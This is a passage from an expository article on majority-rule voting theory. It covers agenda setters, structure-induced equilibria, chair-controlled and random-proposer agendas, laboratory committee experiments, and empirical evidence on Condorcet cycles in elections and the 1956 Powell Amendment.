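| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 30 | 70 |
| 45 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 |

When the status quo is below 50, the result is 100 minus the status quo. The median voter ends up as far from 50 as before, so being able to vote "no" protects this voter from a loss but brings no gain. When the status quo is 50 or above, the official's best choice is to leave the budget alone. If anybody could make a proposal, somebody would propose 50 and win. Under Shapiro and Talmon's scoring rule, 50 is on the list from the start because it is a member's ideal point.

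A standing status quo thus limits a lone proposer only if voters find it tolerable. Voters can gain when the official may spend some money without asking them. Raising the fallback from 10 to 45, for example, cuts the approved budget from 90 to 55. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a proposal before the US Congress to review every programme's budget from zero at least once every five years. If Congress would never let a programme lapse, the threat of a zero budget helps the agency that runs it.

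Oregon's required votes on school district budgets later provided a test. Until 1987, the fallback if voters rejected a budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

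Romer and Rosenthal also showed that a status quo can create a cycle where there was none. Their example is a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. A simplified version has three voters who rank the old bridge, a medium one and a large one:

- the first voter: old, medium, large
- the second voter: medium, large, old
- the third voter: large, old, medium

The third voter would rather keep the old bridge than pay for a medium one. Between the two new bridges, medium wins. Adding the old bridge to the ballot creates a cycle, in which old beats medium, medium beats large and large beats old. If only the department can make proposals, it proposes the large bridge, which beats the old one, and voting ends. Shapiro and Talmon's 2019 rules give the same result, because the large bridge is the only viable proposal.

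The model gives a definite answer because it makes strong assumptions. Rosenthal himself later wrote, in *The Setter Model* (1990), that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

### One issue at a time

Legislatures usually divide the right to propose among several bodies. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, analysed a legislature in which each committee has its own area of responsibility and the full body can amend committee bills only within limits. If every proposal can change only one issue, the group adopts the median position on each. This policy is a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning that it is stable under the rules even though other policies would beat it in a direct majority vote.

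On the triangle with corners A (0, 0), B (8, 0) and C (4, 6.93), the stable point is (4, 0), the midpoint of AB. This is the same point as when a constitution treated the two issues as separate components. B and C both prefer (5, 1), but nobody may propose it because it changes both issues at once. The table shows how the group moves to (4, 0) when the status quo is Q, at (1.5, 2.6).

| Vote | Change | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | In favour |
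|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First issue | (1.5, 2.6) to (4, 2.6) | 3.00 to 4.77 | 7.00 to 4.77 | 5.00 to 4.33 | B, C |
| Second issue | (4, 2.6) to (4, 0) | 4.77 to 4.00 | 4.77 to 4.00 | 4.33 to 6.93 | A, B |

Each change beats the status quo it faces. Yet A and C are both worse off at (4, 0) than at Q, and the rules prevent them from going back in one step. Looking ahead does not help them, because C expects the second vote to pass in any case and prefers (4, 0) to (1.5, 0), so C still supports the first change.

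Riker objected that people who dislike what an institution produces can try to change the institution, and his objection applies to these rules too. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, a study of party government in the US House of Representatives, calls this the most important criticism of Shepsle's approach.

The triangle example supports Riker's view. A group that sets the budgets for roads and schools can vote on each budget, or it can vote on the total and then on the difference between the two. The second method turns the axes of the policy space by 45 degrees. Suppose the triangle's voters can first choose axes turned anticlockwise by 10, 40 or 70 degrees and then vote on one issue at a time.

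| Axes turned by | Outcome | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | (5.06, 0.89) | 5.14 | 3.07 | 6.13 |
| 40 degrees | (4.69, 3.94) | 6.13 | 5.14 | 3.07 |
| 70 degrees | (2.24, 2.10) | 3.07 | 6.13 | 5.14 |

A and B prefer 10 degrees to 40, B and C prefer 40 to 70, and A and C prefer 70 to 10, so a vote on how to define the issues cycles just as a vote on policies does.

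Rules often last, however. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, discusses a response to Riker's concern, which is to treat rules as part of a wider equilibrium of people's behaviour rather than as fixed from outside. On this view, a rule survives if nobody able to change it expects to gain by doing so, perhaps because changing it is slow or would invite others to do the same.

### One chair, and voters who look ahead

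A voter who looks ahead compares the final outcomes that would follow from passing or rejecting a proposal. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that, with such voters, a chair who has to fix the whole agenda in advance can reach only policies that the status quo does not cover.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, the published version of their paper on the polity, let the chair choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In their example, the chair ranks four policies w, x, y, z, in that order, and three voters rank them as follows:

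- the first voter: z, w, x, y
- the second voter: x, y, z, w
- the third voter: y, z, w, x

The initial status quo is z, the chair's least favourite policy. There are three votes, each between the chair's proposal and the current status quo, and only the policy that survives the last vote takes effect. In that vote, the chair proposes their favourite among the policies that beat the status quo. Working backwards from there gives the final result in every situation.

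| Policy in force | Result with one vote left | With two votes left | With three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

The chair first proposes y. If it passes, the group will end at w; if it fails, the group will end at x. The first and third voters prefer w to x, so they vote for y, even though the first voter likes y least. For the same reason they then vote for x, and finally for w. All three voters rank w below z, the policy they started with. They cannot keep z, because everyone knows that the second and third voters would abandon it for y in the last vote.

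The theorem depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every policy except the chair's favourite, there must be another that both the chair and a majority prefer. If this holds and there are enough rounds, the chair gets the favourite policy, or something very close to it, whatever the initial status quo. If it fails, the chair cannot do so from some starting points. In the model, the voters know one another's preferences and the number of rounds, and the chair cannot make binding promises about later proposals.

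With Euclidean preferences and three or more issues, the condition holds for almost all combinations of ideal points. With exactly three issues, it is enough that no four ideal points, including the chair's, lie in one plane. Even voters who nearly agree with one another are not protected from a chair who wants something quite different, but their agreement slows the chair down. The result after k rounds is the end of a chain of k majority preferences, so the earlier limit of 2kr on how far policy can move away from the yolk's centre still applies.

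With two issues, the condition always fails if the chair's ideal point lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideal points. The chair who wanted (18, 2.31) is in this position. Applying Ali and colleagues' method to the triangle, with its centre in force, gives these results:

| Rounds | Result | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | Chair's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2.31) | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 14.00 |
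| One | (8, 4.62) | 9.24 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 10.26 |
| Two or more | (9.16, 1.18) | 9.24 | 1.65 | 7.73 | 8.91 |

From (9.16, 1.18), A and the chair want to move in exactly opposite directions, and no change the chair likes would benefit both B and C, so no proposal that suits the chair can pass. The chair still gets a policy that would lose to the original status quo by two votes to one, but not (18, 2.31), which voters who did not look ahead would have delivered in four votes. The chair could reach that point by committing in advance to a complete plan for every possible vote, or by adding a third issue so that the four ideal points no longer lie in one plane.

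A similar result holds for dividing money. Suppose three voters each hold a third of a fund and the chair has nothing. In each round, the chair can take one voter's share with the consent of the other two, who lose nothing in that round. If the voters foresee all three rounds, two of them expect to end with nothing whether or not they resist the first proposal. The chair gets the whole fund in three rounds, provided that voters who are indifferent between two results treat them consistently. Three rounds are enough for any threshold up to two thirds, and a higher threshold only lengthens the process unless it gives somebody a veto. Without a veto, supermajority rules do not stop the chair from taking the fund, though they can stop a cycle on the triangle.

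The chair's power also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues compare their result with work by Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and by Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014), in which the chair can always make another proposal. Under that rule, the group in the four-policy example moves from z to y and stays there. A majority prefers x to y, but they reject x because they know the chair would go on from x to w, and a majority prefers y to w. The freedom to reopen every decision kept the triangle's voters cycling, but here it protects voters from the chair. A chair without a deadline has a reason to create one, for instance by attaching the proposal to a bill that must pass by a certain date.

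### Proposers drawn at random

Incentives change when a permanent chair loses the right to propose. Gersbach and Valkanova's *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024, revised August 2026) models a very large group choosing a point on a line. In each round, a randomly drawn member makes a proposal, the group votes on it against the status quo, and the winner becomes the next status quo. The number of rounds is fixed, and only the last winner takes effect.

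Suppose ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the status quo is 30 and there are two rounds. The first proposer wants 80. In a single vote, this member would propose 70, as Romer and Rosenthal's official does. But with 70 in force, the second proposer can pass any policy between 30 and 70. The final policy then has a 30 per cent chance of being 30, a 30 per cent chance of being 70, and otherwise falls somewhere between them, with an average of 50.

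If the first proposer suggests 50 instead, it passes and nothing can beat it in the second round. Gersbach and Valkanova assume that a member's loss is the square of the distance between the result and their ideal point. For a member who wants 80, the loss is 900 from a certain 50 and about 1,193 on average from the gamble, so even that member proposes 50.

They prove that the median wins within two rounds if the initial status quo or the first proposer is not too extreme, or if opinion is not too lopsided. Under weaker limits on lopsidedness, the median wins within six rounds with a probability above 96.8 per cent. This bound assumes that each of the first five proposers has an even chance of being extreme enough to avoid the median. The winners are the same if voters do not look ahead.

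The assumption about losses matters because, if the member who wants 80 minded every unit of distance equally, the gamble and the certain 50 would be equally good. More importantly, proposing the median protects against a worse outcome only because no later proposal can defeat it. In the triangle, every policy can be defeated, and Gersbach and Valkanova leave groups with cycles to future research.

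Gersbach's *Propose or Vote* (2025) makes each member choose between proposing and voting. Those who choose to vote then decide between two proposals drawn at random. With an odd number of members on a line, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes, and that member's ideal point takes effect at once. With an even number, extreme proposals can also win. If four members want −4, −3, 3 and 4, there is an equilibrium in which the outer two propose their own ideal points, the inner two split their votes, and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. Gersbach removes such equilibria by adding an artificial voter to make the number odd and by putting all the proposals through a series of votes.

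### When every policy takes effect

In the models of Ali and colleagues and of Gersbach, only the final policy takes effect. A law or a benefit programme usually takes effect once it is adopted and stays in force until something replaces it. Members then care about the whole series of policies, and each decision also sets the status quo for the next. Whether policy settles down depends largely on what the group is deciding.

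David Baron studied this in 1996 for programmes that vary along a line, with proposers drawn at random. In his model, policy moves towards the median member's ideal point and stays there once it arrives. A proposer who pulls policy far to one side leaves a status quo that lets an opponent pull it just as far to the other, and this threat encourages proposers to moderate.

Tasos Kalandrakis reached the opposite result in 2004 for three members who divide a fixed sum in every period. In his equilibrium, whatever the initial division, the group eventually reaches a point after which each proposer takes everything. If the first member has the whole sum and the second may propose, the second proposes to take it all. The third gets nothing and has the same chance of proposing next whether or not the proposal passes, so has no reason to refuse. The money then changes hands whenever a different member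 gets to propose, even though the status quo is on every ballot and everybody looks ahead.

A lasting status quo can also help. Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan (2014) modelled two parties that share a budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. They compared spending that lapses every year with mandatory spending, which continues until both parties agree to change it. Mandatory spending leads to more of the public good, and can be better for both parties from the outset if they are patient, power changes hands often and their views on the public good are not too far apart. As in Oregon, a better fallback strengthens the side that cannot propose.

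On the triangle, voters who look ahead may keep changing the policy or may settle on one. Suppose each policy lasts a year, P is in force and everybody expects the cycle to continue. A and C can adopt Q now or block it for a year. The table gives their distances from the policy over the next six years.

| Choice | A's distances | C's distances |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt Q now | 3, 7, 5, 3, 7, 5 | 5, 3, 7, 5, 3, 7 |
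| Block Q for a year | 5, 3, 7, 5, 3, 7 | 7, 5, 3, 7, 5, 3 |

The totals are the same, but adopting Q brings the good years forward. If A and C discount later years at any constant rate, both vote for Q. At each later step, the pair that benefits votes for the change for the same reason, so the cycle continues even though everyone foresees it.

Suppose that the centre is in force and everybody expects any departure from it to start the cycle again. The centre is 4.62 units from each voter, while the policies in the cycle are 5 units away on average. If the voters care almost as much about distant years as about the next one, all three vote to keep the centre. With P in force, A and C would also choose the centre over Q for the same reason.

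Shapiro and Talmon's 2026 rule makes this restraint harder, because it calculates support from ideal points instead of asking members to vote on each proposal. When the centre is in force, A alone can propose the midpoint of AB. The rule counts B as a supporter because the midpoint is nearer to B's ideal point than the centre is, even if B expects to lose from what follows and would have voted against it.

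## Laboratory experiments with committees

When the members' ideal points form a triangle, the group cycles if they always vote for the nearer policy but can settle if they restrain themselves. Votes in parliaments are poor evidence of how people behave in this situation, because nobody can observe exactly what the members want. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the participants' preferences by giving each an ideal point on a map of possible decisions and paying them more the nearer the group's decision is to it. By moving one person's ideal point, the experimenter can create or remove a core and compare the results.

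### Committees with and without a core

The standard design comes from Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). Committees of five chose a point on a two-dimensional board, starting from a status quo at the edge that suited none of them. Any member could ask for the floor and propose another point, and the committee voted on it against the status quo. A winning proposal became the new status quo. Members could also move to adjourn, and if a majority agreed, the current status quo became the committee's only decision and determined everyone's payment. Members could learn how the others ranked the proposals, but the experimenters forbade them to say how much money a result was worth to them, partly to prevent private deals.

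The status quo was therefore an option in every vote, and any proposal that won replaced it. Only the members' choices, including the choice to adjourn, could stop a cycle.

In one series of 40 committees, one member's ideal point was the core, and decisions clustered closely around it. In another series, Fiorina and Plott moved that point a little, which emptied the core, but decisions still clustered in the middle of the board and were only slightly more spread out. The size of the payments mattered more. Decisions differed considerably between high and low stakes, and Fiorina and Plott doubted that experiments in which participants have little to gain can teach much about politics.

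Committee decisions did not always fall so close to the core. In *Experiments on the Core*, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1981) reported that the choices of committees with open discussion depended on more than whether a core existed, and called the results "disconcerting".

### Explaining the clusters

Fiorina and Plott had no theory to explain their finding. According to *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making* (Grofman and Godfrey 2014), they compared their results with 14 models and could clearly reject more than half. The models that did best when there was a core did not explain the outcomes in committees without one.

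The uncovered set, the policies that no other policy covers, later filled this gap. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006), in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, reanalysed nearly a dozen of the classic experiments and found about 90 per cent of the decisions inside the set. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, ran new experiments with groups of five on computers and groups of 35 on paper. Decisions again fell in or near the uncovered set, and when the experimenters changed the ideal points, the decisions moved with the set. But decisions inside it were not necessarily stable, because majorities could still replace one uncovered policy with another.

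The 90 per cent figure is less impressive the more of the board the uncovered set takes up. For the three voters of the triangle, the uncovered set is the whole triangle, so nearly any reasonable decision would count as a success. A rival explanation also does equally well. Joseph Godfrey, Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman showed that about 90 per cent of the decisions in the same experiments are policies with small win sets. These policies lie close to the "strong point", the policy with the smallest win set. On this explanation, a policy is more likely to survive a series of challenges if few others can beat it. On the triangle, the strong point is the centre. The policies that beat P cover about 2.7 times the area of those that beat the centre.

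Grofman and Godfrey point out that the two explanations make nearly the same predictions when the yolk is small, and that neither describes how a committee gets from one proposal to the next. The experiments therefore give clearer evidence of where committees tend to stop than of why they stop there.

### How a meeting ends

A committee's decision depends partly on the rule for ending the meeting. In earlier experiments, Peter Halfpenny and Michael Taylor ended a meeting as soon as one motion had beaten five others. Fiorina and Plott checked how this rule would have affected their 40 committees with a core. In 17 of them, at least one proposal beat five or more rivals but was not the final decision, so the result would have been different if members had behaved the same way under the other rule.

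An experiment published in 2018 compared three ways of ending a meeting, using groups of five and two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements of ideal points. Voting to adjourn and stopping after a fixed time gave similar results. When the chair decided when to end the meeting, the results suited the chair better, and meetings could last more than three times as many rounds.

All these rules end a cycle whether or not the group has found a policy it wants to keep. If the triangle's voters adjourn with Q in force, B and C still prefer R. The voters may stop because they are tired, because further talk takes time, or because they fear what would come after R. Herzberg and Wilson (1987), in *Equilibrium Results in Committee Settings*, argued that most institutions impose such decision costs and that large enough costs are sufficient to produce stable choices. Similarly, in the earlier calculation,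 a cost of half a unit per unit moved kept the triangle's voters at the centre, but that cost came from changing the policy, while this one comes from continuing the meeting.

Experimenters can find out whether a committee would have stayed with its decision only by calling the same people back to decide again.

### Agendas in a flying club and in the laboratory

Agenda control sometimes works on real groups. Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which types. They drew up an agenda to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. The agenda did not match whole fleets against each other. As Levine and Plott explain in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, groups with many options often narrow the range first and then choose from what is left.

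A group can do this by voting on sets of options. In Condorcet's paradox, three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Suppose each votes for the set that contains their favourite.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a, or else b and c | b against c | b |
| b, or else a and c | a against c | c |
| c, or else a and b | a against b | a |

The chair can get any of the three by choosing which option stands alone in the first vote. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tested the idea from the club in the laboratory. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they could not yet say how wide that range is.

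One limit on the chair's power is that voters may look ahead. In the first row of the table, the third voter can foresee that b will win the second vote. This voter prefers a to b, so voting for a in the first vote gives a better result and defeats the chair's plan. In experiments by Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt, published in 1989, committee members did not vote this way in their first meeting, but some began to after repeating the same agenda several times. A chair therefore has more power over a group that meets once than over one that meets repeatedly.

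### Beginning or ending with the status quo

Committees can put the status quo first or last on the agenda. In a forward agenda, like Fiorina and Plott's, the committee votes on each proposal against the policy that has survived so far. In a backward agenda, it votes on the proposals against one another, then on the survivor against the original status quo. Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, describe the final vote against the status quo as an important and common variant.

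In the earlier example, where P is in force, this final vote rejects R because R loses to P. A forward agenda that takes up Q and then R ends with R.

Rick Wilson compared the two procedures in committee experiments in 1986. Like the other experiments of the period, his gave no sign that committees without a core make chaotic decisions, which makes the benefit of a final vote hard to see in the laboratory. Fiorina and Plott's committees started from a policy that nobody liked. Nearly any decision in the middle of the board would have beaten it, so a final vote between the two would have changed little. The protection a final vote gives matters more when the starting policy is decent, as it often is for an organisation that already works.

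### Dividing money again and again

In *The dynamics of distributive politics*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2011) reported what they describe as the first laboratory experiment on bargaining in which each decision becomes the next status quo. Committees of three Princeton students divided 60 units of money in every round. Each member entered a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the committee voted on it against the current division. The winning division determined that round's payments and became the status quo for the next. A die roll decided whether another round followed.

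In the simplest version, one of the four possible divisions gave each member 20, and the other three gave 30 each to two members and nothing to the third. Any two members could gain by leaving the equal split, so there was no Condorcet winner. The committees chose the equal split in only 24 of 291 decisions. When members voted between the equal split and an unequal one that gave them 30, they took the 30 in 68 of 80 votes.

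In a second version, the unequal divisions gave one member 30 and the other two 15 each. The equal split of 20 each was now a Condorcet winner, and committees chose it in 136 of 215 decisions. Once it was in force, it survived the next round 94 per cent of the time. But an unequal division was followed by another unequal one 70 per cent of the time, even though two of the three members would have gained from the equal split. Members facing a choice between 15 and 20 nearly always voted for 20, so unequal divisions persisted because the equal split was often not proposed. Members who had 15 proposed it only 37 per cent of the time, and 57 per cent of the time they proposed to take the 30 themselves. Keeping the status quo on the ballot does not help a group find its best policy if nobody proposes that policy.

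In a third version, members could propose any division in whole units. The table shows the results for the two chances of another round.

| | Chance of another round: 5 in 6 | Chance of another round: 3 in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One member took most of the money | 11% | 26% |
| Two members shared most of it | 46% | 64% |
| All three got roughly equal shares | 43% | 10% |
| After a two-way split, the same pair shared again | 56% | 35% |
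| After a two-way split, a different pair shared | 23% | 45% |
| After an equal split, another equal split | 88% | 42% |

In the right-hand column, the pair that shared the money changed more often than it stayed the same. The theory of majority cycles describes this shifting of coalitions, which happened with the status quo on every ballot. Where members expected to play longer, many committees settled on equal shares and kept them, although any two members could have taken the third's money. That finding comes from only one session, so it is weaker evidence than the size of the difference suggests.

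The results contradict the equilibrium described earlier, in which whoever proposes takes everything. Battaglini and Palfrey explain them by supposing that each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, without assuming that people are generous. A steady 20 is then better than an income that jumps between 60 and nothing, so members have a reason to protect an equal division. Battaglini and Palfrey's estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls was similar to estimates from auction and lottery experiments. Still, 83 per cent of votes in the longer games and 92 per cent in the shorter ones went to the option that paid the voter more in that round. The difference between the two columns came mainly from what members proposed.

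### Choosing points again and again

Experiments with repeated decisions on a plane are closer to the problem of the moving status quo. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) took two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements of ideal points, one with a core and one without, and had committees decide many times with the same preferences. Over time, decisions moved away from the core. Again, removing the core made no noticeable difference.

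A follow-up in Cologne used 48 committees of five, each of which made 20 decisions on a board of 200 by 150 units. In each period, a randomly chosen member could keep the status quo or propose another point, and the result became the next status quo. Half of the committees had a core. In the other half, one ideal point was 15 units from where it had to be for a core to exist. The experiment also varied how far apart the other four ideal points were, but kept each in the same direction from the core, so Plott's condition held equally well at either distance.

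| Ideal points | Core | Spread of a committee's decisions | Average move per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | Yes | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Close together | No | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| Far apart | Yes | 40.7 | 24.9 |
| Far apart | No | 44.3 | 27.5 |

Removing the core changed little. Only the difference in the average move when ideal points were close together came close to statistical significance. Spreading the ideal points out roughly tripled the instability, with or without a core. The size of the yolk does not explain this increase, since its radius, calculated from the ideal points, is 6.5 units in the second row and 7.3 in the fourth.

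The committees with a core departed furthest from the theory's predictions. When a policy is in the core, at most two of the five members can gain from any change, so the committee can leave only if at least one member votes for a change without gaining from it. Fifteen of the 24 committees with a core adopted it at some point, and 12 of those 15 later left it.

The proposers were also less greedy than Romer and Rosenthal's official, who takes as much as voters will accept. On average, their proposals were 21 to 23 units from the best one they could have passed when ideal points were far apart, and about 6 units when ideal points were close together. In a quarter of all decisions, the proposer suggested an outcome that paid them less than the status quo.

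### Fairness, talk and small stakes

Fairness is a plausible reason. In Cologne, the committees with a core chose points shifted towards the member whose ideal point was furthest from the core. Proposals that raised the lowest payment in the group were more likely to pass, and about one vote in ten went to the option that paid the voter less. Another experiment by the Cologne researchers kept the uncovered set in the same place and varied how fair the available policies were. The results supported the view that the uncovered set, which assumes selfish voters, does not explain majority decisions on its own.

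Battaglini and Palfrey found little sign of such motives. The two findings may be compatible, because generosity was cheaper in Cologne. A member's ideal point paid 1,000 tokens, worth one euro, so giving up 50 tokens cost five cents. At Princeton, a member who chose the equal split over a two-way split gave up a third of their income for that round. If so, the Cologne committees' restraint may not carry over to decisions about wages or taxes. It may carry over to a club or a cooperative whose members know one another, since the anonymous laboratory participants had less reason to be kind.

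Discussion also matters, and the Cologne and Princeton committees had none. David Baron, Renee Bowen and Salvatore Nunnari tested its effect in 2017 with committees that divided money repeatedly, each division becoming the next status quo. Members of some committees could not communicate, while others could send either public or private messages. Public messages led to more divisions that included every member, and private messages led to more that left somebody out. In both cases, coalitions formed more often and lasted longer than they did without communication. Discussion can therefore slow a cycle, but the result may be a lasting majority that excludes the same person each time.

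Talk can also mislead people unintentionally. In Fiorina and Plott's experiment, members whose highest-paying points were at the edge of the board asked the others to move the decision towards them. Many participants wrongly assumed that everybody's payments followed the same scale. If the central members gave in, those at the edge earned considerably more than the central members did.

Laboratory committees are probably a hard test for majority rule because they are small. Yolks are usually largest in small groups, so instability should be easier to find in a committee of five than in a parliament. Students are an unusual population, but not obviously naive. In *Transcript of a Five-Member Committee Experiment* (1976), Plott describes a committee of second-year law students as "skilled in strategic behavior" and "sensitive to moral concerns".

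### No test of the Shapiro–Talmon rules

No experiment appears to have tested Shapiro and Talmon's rules on people. The closest designs, from Princeton and Cologne, put a single proposal to a vote against the status quo in each round. Neither had a list of competing proposals, so neither could compare the conservative rule with the preference rule or show whether members would add a proposal just to create a cycle.

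The 2026 scoring rule calculates support from ideal points, so members could not vote against their own earnings, as some members in Cologne did. An experiment could give the same ideal points to two sets of committees, let one set vote and apply the scoring rule to the other, and compare how far policy moves over 20 decisions.

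## Observed votes in parliaments and referendums

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer preferences from votes, and most votes reveal little. A cross on a ballot paper gives a first choice, and a yes/no vote gives a single comparison. To find a majority cycle among three options, researchers need to know how the voters would choose between the options in each pair.

The word "cycle" also has two meanings. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, calls a cycle static if majorities prefer b to a, c to b and a to c, and dynamic if the group actually adopts a, then b, then c, then a again. A static cycle depends only on preferences, so a group can have one without ever changing its policy. Nearly all the evidence from real votes concerns static cycles.

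### Cycles among candidates and parties

Ranked ballots are the best source, since a voter who numbers the candidates shows a preference between every two of them. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how many elections in four collections of such ballots had a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998 to 2024 | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
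| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Australia, 2015 to 2023 | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Polls on a free website | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% |

The polls in the last row are small. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 voters and nine options on average. With so few voters, two options often tie, so the 26.4 per cent is only an upper limit on how often a cycle prevented a winner.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) helps to separate the two causes. Its collection covers many kinds of ranking, including sports results and lists of cities. In 86 per cent of cases one option beats all the others, and in another 8 per cent some option ties at least once but never loses. In the remaining 6 per cent every option loses to some other, which guarantees a cycle, because repeatedly moving to an option that beats the current one must eventually lead back to an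 earlier option. Among the city rankings the corresponding shares are 37, 28 and 35 per cent, so the shares depend heavily on the type of data.

Political elections consistently have some of the lowest rates of majority cycles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found that 13 of 1,171 elections had no Condorcet winner. Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon" (quoted in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, 2015).

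Both American exceptions were close three-way contests. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Both cities use instant-runoff counting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. Hutchinson and Worlobah won under this method. Condorcet's method of dropping the smallest majority would also have elected Hutchinson, but it would have elected Arab instead of Worlobah.

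Gordon was the sitting council member, so the Minneapolis election also had a status quo of a kind. With Gordon as the status quo, Arab was the only viable candidate and would have won under Shapiro and Talmon's 2019 rules. The city instead elected Worlobah, whom a majority liked less than Gordon. But if the same voters had returned with Arab in office, only Worlobah would have been viable, and with Worlobah in office, only Gordon, so the status quo would have moved around the cycle.

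### Surveys of national elections

Few countries use ranked ballots for national elections, so Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, the source of the earlier figure of one cycle in 253 elections. Respondents in 59 countries rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale after elections between 1996 and 2021. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings of 424,413 people into rankings, with each respondent's unrated parties last, and compared every pair.

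None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. To test whether chance in choosing respondents mattered, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey. The cycle was absent from 74 per cent of the Peruvian samples. Once they weighted the survey to correct for groups of voters it had missed, Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 97 per cent. They also found cycles lower down the rankings in 5 of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

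One of their examples shows why even close contests rarely cycle. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Green Left by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat the Green Left. Reversing the first two results would create a cycle. Sixteen extra respondents could do this, but only if all of them ranked the Green Left first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only about 5 per cent of respondents had that ranking, because few supporters of a party on one side prefer the party on the other side to the one in between. Random sampling error is very unlikely to add 16 such people and nobody else.

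Majority cycles can be rare even when voters do not agree on a single left-right line. Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying factors to describe the ratings in 49 per cent of elections, and two in another 34 per cent. Most of these electorates therefore resemble the ones for which Plott's theorem rules out a stable policy, yet majority preferences among the parties almost never formed a cycle. This matches the simulations, in which cycles are rare among a few candidates even when they occur across the whole policy space.

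Barbaro and Kurella's result is less conclusive about who wins. They mention a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections. It found an unbeaten party in every election, but a party that beat all the others in only a few.

None of these counts tests the theorems about policies. Ingham points out that a survey can compare six parties but not the infinitely many ways to divide a budget. Researchers can fill the gap by assuming that voters prefer compromises to extremes, but that assumption already implies that there is a Condorcet winner for a single tax rate and none for a budget with three headings. Ingham thinks Mackie was wrong to treat stable laboratory committees as a refutation of the theorems, because the experimenters had deliberately given their committees preferences that cycle. The stability showed only that a static cycle need not become a dynamic one.

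### The Powell Amendment

Riker's most famous example of a cycle that changed a political decision comes from the US House of Representatives in 1956. The House was considering a bill to spend $1.6 billion on building schools. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from Manhattan, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that did not comply with the Supreme Court's decisions against segregation. On 5 July the House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). It then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

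In Riker's account, a majority had wanted the original bill, and the amendment killed it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, explain why this requires a cycle when everybody votes sincerely. The original bill must beat the status quo, the amended bill must beat the original, and the status quo must beat the amended bill. Three groups with the following rankings would produce exactly that, if any two of them together had a majority:

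- Supporters of both school aid and desegregation: amended bill, original bill, no bill
- Southern Democrats who wanted aid: original bill, no bill, amended bill
- Opponents of federal aid: no bill, amended bill, original bill

The House voted on only two of the three comparisons. It never voted on the original bill against the status quo, so the cycle depends on an estimate of how that vote would have gone.

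The third group's ranking is also uncertain. Opponents of aid may have disliked the amended bill even more than the original and voted for the amendment only to defeat the bill. In that case the second and third groups both preferred the original bill to the amended one, so the original was a Condorcet winner and the amendment won its majority through tactical voting. According to *Assuming irrational actors* (Mackie 2003), Riker's first version of the story allowed for either a natural cycle or tactical voting, and his second version dropped the natural cycle.

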